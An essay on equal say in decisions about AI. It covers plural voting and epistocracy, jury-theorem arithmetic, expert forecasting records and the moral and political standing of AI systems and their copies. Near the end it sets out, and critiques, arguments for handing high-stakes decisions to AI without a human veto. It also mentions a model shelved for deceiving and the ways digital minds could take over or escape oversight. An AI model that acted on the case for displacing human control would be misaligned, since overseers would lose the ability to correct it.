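In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult should have a vote, but that some should have more than one. He thought good government required wide suffrage, yet he feared most voters would be manual labourers with too little political understanding. He therefore proposed extra votes for educated people, judged by their occupation or an examination. In a pamphlet of 1859 he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. But he held that the educated should never have enough extra votes to overrule everyone else.

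*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes the common reading of Mill's plural voting as a temporary measure on the way to equal votes. Mill also held, as Kirby notes, that everyone's happiness has equal weight. He saw no conflict between this and unequal votes, because he expected the doctor to use his extra votes for the labourer's good as well as his own.

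The American philosopher Jason Brennan would go further and adopt a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, that restricts the vote to people with enough political knowledge, perhaps tested by an exam. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) argues that citizens have a right to competent rule and that universal suffrage violates it. Brennan compares electorates to juries. If a jury convicts a woman because she is Romanian, to take an example from the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the court has no right to punish her. Brennan explains this with his competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He thinks the principle also applies to voters because elections have these kinds of effects.

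Estlund, another American philosopher, holds that a distribution of power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. Brennan admits that his own proposal doesn't meet this standard, because people who fail the exam could reasonably object to it. He concludes that universal and restricted suffrage are both unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less unjust and probably leads to better results.

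An exam may also select the wrong people. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that political competence includes the motivation to vote morally, which no exam can test. An engineer could answer every question about a model's safeguards correctly and still favour its release because she owns shares in the company. Exams can leave out things that disadvantaged people know best, such as which services their neighbourhood could not do without. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* would put most of the burden on political parties instead. If they offered only sound programmes, voters could easily be competent enough to choose between them. Similarly, independent evaluators could rule out reckless release plans before anyone else chose among the rest.

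The competence principle disqualifies bad judges without entitling good ones to rule. Brennan, quoted in Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2016), compares incompetent voters to an incompetent surgeon we are forced to accept. But even a brilliant surgeon may not operate on an adult who refuses. Releasing a model is not an act of force, but if the principle also covers other ways of changing people's prospects, a developer's board violates it by approving a release the board does not understand.

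### When unequal votes give better answers

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that the accuracy of a vote depends on the number of voters as well as their ability. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same chance, above 50 per cent, of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, which beats a single expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

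When voters differ in ability, the most accurate rule gives each of them a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. This assumes that the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand and that both mistakes are equally bad. The formula follows from the way evidence adds up:

1. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to vote for an option if it is correct as if it is wrong. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9.
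2. A vote from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.
3. Because the mistakes are independent, the effects of several votes multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can add up weights as we would add up votes.
4. The logarithm of 9 is about 5.4 times the logarithm of 1.5, so the expert should have about 5.4 times the weight.

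If five of the weaker voters disagree with the expert, their votes multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is less than her 9, so her view should prevail. If a sixth joins them, the multiplier rises to 11.4 and she should lose. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. Mill's five or six votes for a doctor would fit the formula if labourers were right 60 per cent of the time and doctors were right between 88 and 92 per cent of the time.

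The weights matter most in small groups. If the expert and two of the weaker voters have equal votes, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time, less often than she would be alone. With a hundred weaker voters, the best weights raise accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.8 per cent. A large public whose members judge independently therefore loses little by keeping votes equal.

Giving better judges more votes also requires knowing how good each voter's judgement is. Suppose that five people are each right 60 per cent of the time, but officials mistakenly believe that one of them is right 90 per cent of the time and give her 5.4 votes. She can now outvote the other four combined, so the group is right 60 per cent of the time instead of the 68.3 per cent it would reach with equal votes.

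Where good records exist, choosing the best judges can help a great deal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs scored 0.26 points below a team of professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals. The scores do not show whether the extra programs were worse or repeated one another's mistakes.

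Shared mistakes undo both mathematical results. Suppose that for one question in five, everyone sees the same misleading evidence. Each voter is right 20 per cent of the time on those questions and 70 per cent of the time on the others, so the average is still 60 per cent. A majority of 101 is right only about 80 per cent of the time, because it gets almost every misleading question wrong, and a billion more voters would not help. With three voters the figure is still 64.8 per cent, so a small trial would not reveal the problem.

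The formula's weights are also wrong when people share mistakes. Suppose five experts, each right 90 per cent of the time, rely on the same safety report and always agree. The formula gives them about 27 votes, enough to defeat ten independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. But the experts are offering a single judgement, worth 5.4 votes. If all ten voters disagree with it, the odds are more than six to one that the ten are right. A developer's staff could easily resemble the five experts, because they have similar training and read the same test results.

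### How well AI experts forecast

Some people do forecast better than others, but credentials are a poor guide to who they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock collected specialists' predictions, waited, and found them about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. He later identified a small group of people who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. The Arabic edition of Harford's column gives scores from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, with Tetlock as its chief scientist. Superforecasters score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. (The best AI forecaster scores 68.8, which raises the question of whether people should defer to machines.)

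In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to predict a range of events. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a gap as large as that between a middling participant and one in the bottom 3 per cent. As Condorcet would have expected, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

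Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Because nearly all of them made the same error, pooling their forecasts could not correct it.

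The institute has since run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The figures below come from its two spring 2026 surveys, which it reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The first three rows give each group's median answer.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
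|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that by the end of 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that length reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

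Only the question about task length in 2026 has a partial answer so far. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts for the end of the year were therefore nearly out of date in May, and the public's forecast was hardly worse than the experts'.

A survey in late 2025 had gone wrong in a similar way. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed.

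Disagreement among experts also accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts therefore don't all make the same errors, but a developer can usually find a qualified one who shares its view. Outsiders can help as well. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers criticised the framing of a question, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

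The case for unequal say depends most on forecasts of catastrophe, where the evidence is weakest. The median expert estimates that, if AI progress is rapid, the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity is 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. Nobody can check these figures yet, and forecasters' records on other questions do not help much. In the 2022 study, participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not hold consistently different views on long-term risks. We can identify people who predict next year's test scores well, but we cannot infer from this who can predict whether a release will end in disaster.

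Skill may not carry over between kinds of question either. A developer wants to know what will happen if it releases a model, which is a conditional question. When the institute tested AI forecasters on such questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Human experts may or may not share this weakness.

### Which risks are worth taking

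Skill at forecasting is not enough to decide which risks are worth taking. Suppose a model seemed equally likely to be safe or dangerous until an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time called it safe. There is now a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it is better on average if releasing a dangerous model would be less than nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. Someone who thinks it would be five times as bad should release the model, and someone who thinks it would be twenty times as bad should wait, even if they agree about every technical fact.

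The expert's training helps with the 90 per cent but only a little with C. She can explain how a failure would unfold, whether anyone could repair the damage and which alternatives exist, and people who didn't know this would set C badly. Similarly, a doctor tells a patient what a treatment's side effects are like, but the patient decides how much pain an extra year of life is worth. However, each patient can choose for herself, while a single release exposes people who would choose differently.

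None of the institute's questions is about what risk is acceptable. The closest is about AI's overall effect, but it mixes a forecast with a judgement about what counts as good. Members of the public are less likely than experts to expect a positive effect, yet they also give a much lower probability to a major disaster, so fear of disaster does not explain their pessimism. They may expect smaller benefits or care more about some of the losses. About two thirds of both groups think that AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but the survey does not show how much either group minds.

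Some people may well have better moral judgement than others, just as some forecast better. But forecasts can be checked against events, and no event will show whether C should have been five or twenty. AI experts are also an unusual group, since people who dislike a technology seldom spend their careers on it. This is a reason not to treat their values as findings of their field, though it does not make those values worse than other people's.

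The jury theorem does not directly support equal votes on such questions either, because it needs an answer that is correct independently of the vote. There might be a correct value of C. But voters may instead be expressing what they want as a group, and Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that any such collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to find it. If they are right, a majority could not be correct about it 98 per cent of the time.

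Values affect how specialists report facts, which makes it hard to let experts settle the facts and everyone else settle the values. Christiano has defended a version of this division, in which citizens choose society's aims and specialists work out the means. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A safety team that calls a model "safe" has made the same kind of decision. If it instead reports a 90 per cent probability that the model is safe, it leaves more of the decision about C to other people, though someone still has to choose which harms to test for.

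### Whether knowing better gives anyone authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Expertise would justify authority only with a further premise that everyone could reasonably accept. Estlund thinks that tests of wisdom fail this condition, because the people who pass may share biases that nobody has yet noticed. Mill's scheme also requires officials to grade adults in a way that Carter's idea of opacity respect forbids.

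Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, make a similar point about computer systems that decide on bail, jobs or loans. They separate accuracy and expertise from what entitles a particular person to decide. A passer-by who might judge bail cases better than the magistrate still may not set bail. They add that many companies exercise powers already given to them by legitimate laws, and that these powers need no new authorisation. A developer could say the same about releasing software. Stone and Mittelstadt's answer would depend on whether the release creates a new kind of power over people, as releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems arguably does.

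Estlund's objection that knowledge does not confer authority still holds when a wrong decision could be catastrophic, but high stakes can create authority in another way. Estlund imagines a flight attendant who gives orders after a plane crash. A passenger who could help the injured has a duty to obey, because it would be wrong of her to refuse. If only one team could prevent an AI disaster, people might have a similar duty to let it take charge. But the example depends on everyone being able to see the wreckage and recognise the attendant. Before an AI system is released, experts disagree about both the danger and who understands it. The emergency argument also supports an order to stop more readily than an order to proceed, although a delay can be fatal to patients who need the system's benefits.

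In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano defends an equal say by appealing to what he calls public equality. He argues that people have an interest in seeing that their society treats them as equals. People disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to favour their own interests and background in their judgements. If a wise minority ruled, everyone else would therefore have to trust that it was counting their interests equally, whereas they can see for themselves whether they have an equal vote.

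If equal votes raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that would mean 80 million more deaths on average, and it is hard to believe that being visibly treated as an equal is worth so much. But Christiano's point about bias matters more when a catastrophe is possible. A developer that will earn billions from a release, and suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, is likely to misjudge how much danger others should accept. This is a reason to give outsiders some power over the decision even if they know less, but it does not show that everyone's power must be equal, since an independent regulator might also correct the bias.

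The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to be one another's inferiors. If some people have lasting power over others, with nothing to balance it, the others are their inferiors even if the powerful are wise and kind. An equal opportunity to influence political decisions prevents this, because no citizen then has more control over the laws than another.

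Kolodny's argument is weakest against a single emergency decision. If the commissioner at the reservoir takes an engineer's advice on one night, the engineer does not become anyone's superior. The argument is much stronger against a company that decides about one powerful model after another. Experts need not subordinate people by making decisions for them if those people can, as equals, appoint, question and dismiss the experts, roughly as democracies already do with central bankers. So Kolodny could accept a panel of specialists who answer to the public, even where errors could be catastrophic. But if only Americans could dismiss the panel, the nurse in Nairobi would still be outside that public. Kolodny is mainly concerned with people who live together in a society, so it is unclear whether she has a complaint on his view.

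## Deciding whether AI systems and enhanced people count equally

Estlund and Kolodny write about adults whose abilities differ only moderately. Technology might widen those differences by enhancing some people's minds or by producing AI systems that reason better than anyone. People already let guardians decide for someone like Dev, and far more capable beings might claim the same power over ordinary adults.

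### Wikler's enhanced majority

The philosopher Daniel Wikler made this argument in a chapter called *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. The economist Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes its main steps:

1. Whether someone is competent depends partly on where she lives. A person with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on certain farms but not in a city.
2. The majority arranges society to suit itself, so people who cannot cope with its arrangements come to harm.
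3. A humane society then supervises these people and takes away some of their rights, while leaving them as much free choice as it safely can.
4. If some people enhanced their intelligence and arranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults would be the ones who could not cope.
5. So the enhanced would be entitled to take away some of ordinary adults' rights in order to protect them.

Suppose nine in ten adults can keep four hundred contract clauses in mind, and everyday contracts have grown to that length. Carla, who has no enhancement, signs one and loses her house. An official then appoints a guardian to sign for her. He may do this precisely because he counts her losses as heavily as anyone else's. Wikler's argument therefore threatens Carla's authority over her own life, even if her interests keep their full weight.

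Gentzel replies in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) that, under classical liberalism, competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to ordinary adults. This reply works if competence is a fixed threshold that ordinary adults pass however clever others become, but Wikler denies that the threshold is fixed in the first step of his argument.

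The threshold is easier to defend if it measures a general ability to understand choices, weigh them and decide. Carla has that ability wherever she lives, even though she cannot follow this contract. But some bioethicists favour a sliding scale, which requires more competence for riskier decisions. *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) argues against it. A sliding scale would be especially bad for Carla, because enhanced people could raise the standard she has to meet just by making everyday transactions riskier.

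In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund compares rule by the wise with paternalism, and allows that taking charge of someone may be justified if her competence is low enough and the other person would do enough better. Enhancement widens the gap in competence between Carla and the official without making Carla less competent. She is therefore protected from being taken charge of if the threshold for "low enough" is fixed, but not if a very wide gap can justify taking charge of someone fairly competent.

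Bromwich and Millum draw a distinction in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that suggests a better way to protect Carla. They hold that competence consists of two rights: a power to alter claims, for example by giving consent, and a claim against paternalism. If Carla can lack that power for a contract she cannot understand and still keep her claim against paternalism, a court could rule that her signature did not bind her. She would keep her house and would not need a guardian.

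Wikler could answer that nobody has a right to rule out every social arrangement that disadvantages less talented people. That is true, but a society can make its contracts less dangerous without granting that right. Ordinary adults who want safer contracts for themselves should also offer them to others now, including people with mild disabilities, who may need a plainer lease more than a guardian.

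### Three routes above the human level

Wikler's enhanced people would have more authority than others, but they would not necessarily matter more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some future being could matter more than humans, so that its life would take priority over a human's as a human's does over a frog's. He sees three ways this might be possible.

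The first way a being might count for more than a person is by having much more of something that already gives people moral standing. A machine might be capable of vastly more pleasure than a person, or might reason far better. Schwitzgebel doubts that this would be enough, because people do not rank one another this way. They do not think, for example, that a woman with intense joys and miseries deserves more consideration than her placid neighbour. He suggests instead a threshold like Rawls's, above which everyone would count equally, including superhuman beings.

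Superhuman beings would be a harder case for this view than differences among people are. Christiano's defence of the human threshold relies on the large gap in reflection between other mammals and people. If an AI system were as far above people as people are above dogs, the same reasoning would suggest a second threshold, with people below it. Schwitzgebel allows that a being might have so much more of a capacity that it differed from people in kind.

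A threshold also does not address differences in the strength of interests. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) distinguishes "super-beneficiaries", whose interests are stronger than any human's, from "super-patients", whose moral status is higher. Suppose that an AI system with interests of its own now runs in the reservoir's east valley, where households would lose 30 units in total in a flood, compared with 40 in the west.

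- If the system is a super-beneficiary that would lose 100 units, flooding the east costs 130, so the commissioner floods the west. She has given every unit the same weight.
- If the system would lose only 5, flooding the east costs 35, so she floods the east. But if the system is a super-patient and each of its units counts three times, the eastern losses come to 45 and she floods the west.

A threshold rules out counting the system's units three times but still allows counting a loss of 100 in full, so anyone who wants to protect the western household from the super-beneficiary has to object to adding up losses at all.

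Schwitzgebel's second route relies on a capacity that people lack and cannot imagine. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and people may have similar limits. If moral standing comes from several features, as Waldron thinks, we have no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. This argument is hard to refute, but a commissioner could not act on it because she could not check a system's claim to have such a capacity. The system's developer might also profit if she believed the claim.

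The third route is for there to be no definite number of individuals. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. Even if none of the copies has any capacity that people lack, equal weight is hard to apply because it is unclear whether to count the monster as one person, a hundred or something in between.

### Citizens without feelings

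Whether an AI system counts at all is a more pressing question than whether it could count for more. Most writers on this question think the answer depends on sentience, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a system with no feelings could still be a full and equal citizen.

They start from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*. There, having the two moral powers is both necessary and sufficient for equal membership of society in questions of justice. Rawls wanted an account of citizens that people with different religions and philosophies could share, so he avoided controversial claims about the soul or the mind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

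1. To have a sense of justice, an ordinary citizen needs to know what the principles of justice are and to judge, for example, whether a policy violates some group's liberties. Neither seems to require any particular experience.
2. She must also want to act on the principles, and wanting might seem to require feelings. On some theories, wanting something includes being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen. On others, it only means being disposed to bring it about, which a system without feelings could be.
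3. The same is true of the capacity for a conception of the good. Some theories of the mental states involved require feelings and others do not.
4. Reasonable people disagree about these theories, so an account of citizens that all of them can share should not assume that feelings are necessary.
5. A system without feelings could therefore have both moral powers.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be "too cute by half" to rely on this disagreement alone, so they also ask what each power is for. A sense of justice enables someone to keep to fair terms of cooperation, and a conception of the good gives her a reason to cooperate at all. They think a system could keep to fair terms and have a reason to cooperate without feeling anything.

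They do not think current systems have the two moral powers, or that the powers will appear on their own as models improve. Rawls attributes the powers to a person over a complete life, whereas a copy of a model may run for only a few minutes. A developer would probably have to build the powers in deliberately, with memory and stable commitments. The system would not have to be superintelligent, since ordinary people have both powers.

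Those who base moral standing on sentience will say that this misses what matters most. If nothing feels good or bad to a system, it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for it, or how it could have interests to weigh. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people owe one another more than good feelings, and that if AI systems are persons, they are owed more too. They also doubt that anyone will soon settle whether computers can be conscious. They cite Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who would give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and Anil Seth, who thinks that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms. Asking the system may not help, because it could falsely deny having experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports a median forecast that 11.5 per cent of digital minds would do so.

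Suppose one system suffers but cannot deliberate, and another deliberates but feels nothing. On Singer's view, the commissioner must count the first system's pain but has nothing to count for the second. On Rawls's view, the second is a citizen, while the first is in the position of an animal, to which people owe compassion but not justice.

Rawls's view also has an awkward result for Dev, who can feel pain but lacks the moral powers. The unfeeling system would have a political standing that he does not. Rawls did not intend his account to explain all moral standing, and a Rawlsian can protect Dev on other grounds. But most people would find it hard to accept that the system is an equal citizen and Dev is not.

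Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four responses to artificial persons. A Rawlsian could add sentience to the requirements for personhood, give up Rawls's account of the person, treat artificial persons exactly like human ones, or accept them as persons and rethink what persons owe one another. They tentatively choose the last, because artificial persons would differ from humans, for example in what it takes for them to continue existing. Lazar had earlier defended giving up Rawls's account. Dev's case is a reason to give it up, or at least to treat the moral powers as only one of several grounds for citizenship.

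The two views conflict less if they apply to different questions. Feelings give a being interests that others should weigh, and the moral powers enable it to take part in a decision. The system that suffers would then have a claim to equal weight for its pain, and the system that deliberates might have a claim to take part in deciding.

### One system and nine hundred copies

Suppose an AI system with both moral powers lives in a town of 100 people and makes 900 copies of itself. The town must decide whether to send its spare electricity to a hospital or a data centre. All 100 people vote for the hospital. The system and its copies prefer the data centre, and so does the developer that built the system.

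| Rule | Votes for the data centre | Votes for the hospital | People's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy, including the original | 901 | 100 | 10% |
| One vote per original | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| One vote per developer | 1 | 100 | 99% |

One vote per copy protects each copy as an individual. After ten years, one copy may have worked in a school and another on a ship, and they may disagree about a great deal. Identical twins also start out as one embryo, and each has a vote. But the rule wrongs the 100 people, who lose control of their town to a system that can multiply at will. Far fewer than 900 copies could decide a vote. If the people split 55 to 45, the original and ten copies could join the smaller side and win by 56 to 55. Whoever paid for the computers would hold much of the real power.

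New copies also share one another's mistakes, like the experts who all relied on the same safety report. Their 901 votes are therefore no better evidence about the best use of the electricity than a single vote.

Giving each original one vote protects the townspeople and removes the reward for copying, but it wrongs copies that have since diverged from the original. The copy on the ship would have only 1/901 of a vote. A developer could also get around the rule by training 900 slightly different systems and calling each one an original, so someone would have to decide how different two systems must be to count separately.

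Giving each developer one vote closes that loophole, though a developer could try to reopen it by founding 900 companies. The rule is easy to apply, and the town knows whom to hold responsible. If the systems have no moral standing, the rule mainly wrongs the other voters, since a company owner who lives in the town votes twice. If the systems do have standing, it wrongs all 901 of them, because the company that profits from their work votes in their place. Dev's sister had a similar conflict of interest when she could cast his vote to protect her own house.

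Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among copied minds, warns that giving every copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying, which many people would want to do.

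Regulation still seems the better choice, because it applies before any copies exist who could be wronged. The town could require permission for each copy and give the copy a vote after several years of separate life. Some people might still make copies illegally, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of those copies even if they have the same moral status as anyone else. This is hard on the copies, who did not choose how they came to exist, but without some limit people could gain votes by breaking the law.

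Interests may need to be counted differently from votes. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right and all 901 systems are in pain, there is 901 times as much pain to relieve as in one system, even if the systems share a single vote. Someone who thinks identical experiences are one experience would count the pain once until the copies begin to differ.

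The copies' combined interests could easily outweigh those of the townspeople. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", partly because mass-produced minds could collectively benefit so much. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one digital mind outweighing a person with many digital minds doing so together. A city's interests can outweigh a village's even though no citizen counts for more than a villager. A defender of equal weight can therefore accept that 901 copies together outweigh Carla and still deny that any one of them counts for more than she does.

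### Being an affected party and having a say

An AI system could be an affected party without taking part in the decision. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expect the public to draw a similar distinction. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, but only 30 per cent would favour further civil rights.

The distinction would matter long before release, because training and testing also affect the system. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The usual safety measures for such a system include confining it, watching it and changing its goals. If Emma has moral standing, these measures could seriously wrong her. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against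 creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should delay them until the ethical problems are resolved.

If a developer creates Emma anyway, equal weight requires it to count the burdens its safety measures place on her, but this does not mean she should have a vote on whether those measures continue. The developer does not yet know whether she is dangerous, and a vote would give her some control over her own test. An advocate with no financial interest in the company could argue for her instead.

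Emma's agreement might not be reliable either, since Bostrom and Shulman warn that a developer can engineer a system's consent. They suggest that people who restrict AI systems for public safety may owe those systems compensation. A developer could store copies of early systems so that the systems can receive compensation once the danger has passed. This would give weight to Emma's losses without giving her control over the safety measures.

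Rights that protect AI systems can also give them power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Property rights carry more of this risk than a right not to suffer, which gives Emma no control over anyone else. If 901 tireless copies could own property, they could eventually own most of the town, even if none of them could vote.

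AI systems can also take part in decisions without counting as affected parties. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would vote on each bill according to that citizen's preferences. Each citizen would have one agent, so copying agents would add no votes. But if every agent used the same model, a single flaw could affect every vote, and the model's developer might have more influence than any citizen.

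### Handing decisions to AI systems

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and revise their values in response. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can design them to be virtuous, whereas evolution did not shape people for that purpose. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

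The argument relies heavily on the history of moral error. Almost every past society committed grave wrongs, so it would be surprising if ours were an exception. People may be making a mistake now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and may later make a worse one by ignoring digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that AI advisers could prevent this, since people often ignore moral advice that they find strange or inconvenient. On this view, giving humans a veto over a much wiser system would be like letting an amateur veto the moves of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

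The proposal requires strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other motives. They must also be good at philosophy, have consistent preferences, remain willing to revise their values, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it deceived more than its predecessor, would not come close to meeting the first condition.

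One way to carry out the proposal would be to give digital minds political rights. They could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions, as the copies did in the town under one vote per copy. Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the objection that this would disenfranchise people. Withholding these rights would disenfranchise a far larger number of digital minds. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. Finally, having a say in decisions may be valuable only because it leads to better ones.

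The appeal to digital minds' own rights is strong if they already exist and have moral standing. It is a much weaker reason to create them, because a mind that is never created cannot be deprived of a vote. The claim that having a say is only a means to better decisions is compatible with a theory based on equal worth, but anyone who starts from equal authority will reject it.

The chess comparison is also less convincing than it looks, because a chess game has a clear winner and there is no comparable test of whether a system has the right values. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers still disagree about many of the relevant questions, which is part of the argument for handing those questions to AI systems.

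Another objection is that people might be unable to hold such a system to account. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. When Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, four fail. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but the other two call for new theory:

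- **Non-domination.** The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if nobody uses that power. Under a government, this requires citizens to be able to contest and control what it does. If they cannot tell when a superintelligence interferes arbitrarily, they cannot contest it, however kind it is.
- **Public justification.** Rawls held that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow. A system's reasons might be excellent and still too complex for any citizen to understand.

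A supporter of the proposal could reply that people can judge an authority by its results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can often check this without understanding how the authority reaches its decisions. Rost answers that people must still be able to assess the authority's record independently.

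Members of parliament can oversee a central bank by reading the inflation figures, questioning the governor and changing the bank's powers. To oversee a superintelligence, they might depend on the system itself to collect the figures, explain them and predict what would happen if they shut it down. The usual safeguards would then all weaken together, because each relies on people's ability to oversee the system.

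Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early transfer of power reversible through a legal process, and suggests that governments could require AI systems from rival companies to agree on a plan. Both precautions would help, but people would have to be able to tell when they need to take power back, and rival systems with similar training might make the same mistakes.

If any AI systems are persons, non-domination is also an objection to permanent human rule over them. Emma has no more power to contest her developer's decisions than people would have to contest a superintelligence's. Pettit's ideal would therefore require an arrangement in which neither group depends on the other's goodwill. Nobody has yet shown how that could work when one group is vastly more capable.

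Giving AI systems narrower tasks would avoid much of the problem. Rost thinks good institutional design could solve several difficulties, including how to limit an authority's scope. For example, the commissioner could let an AI system operate the reservoir's gates, because residents can see whether the valleys flood and can demand the system's removal if they do. Letting the system choose which valley to flood would be much riskier, because the households could see the flooding without ever knowing whether the system had counted their losses equally.

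## Choosing a decision rule that treats people equally

A person or AI system that decides for others needs a rule for choosing based on what those people gain and lose. Many rules treat people equally in the sense that the result stays the same if any two people swap places, a condition known as anonymity. But rules that meet this condition can still give opposite results.

### One hundred people and one release

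Suppose a new model would affect 100 people, and its developer can release it now or wait a year. The numbers are invented. Compared with waiting, releasing it now is worth +2 to each of 55 people, including Ana, who would use the model at work. It is worth +1 to each of 30 people, including Ben, and −12 to each of 15, including Carla, whose hospital runs software that the model can break into.

- If everyone votes for their own interest, release wins by 85 to 15.
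- If the developer adds up gains and losses, the gains come to 140 and the losses to 180. The total is −40, so delay is better.
- If each person has votes in proportion to their stake, delay wins by 180 to 140.

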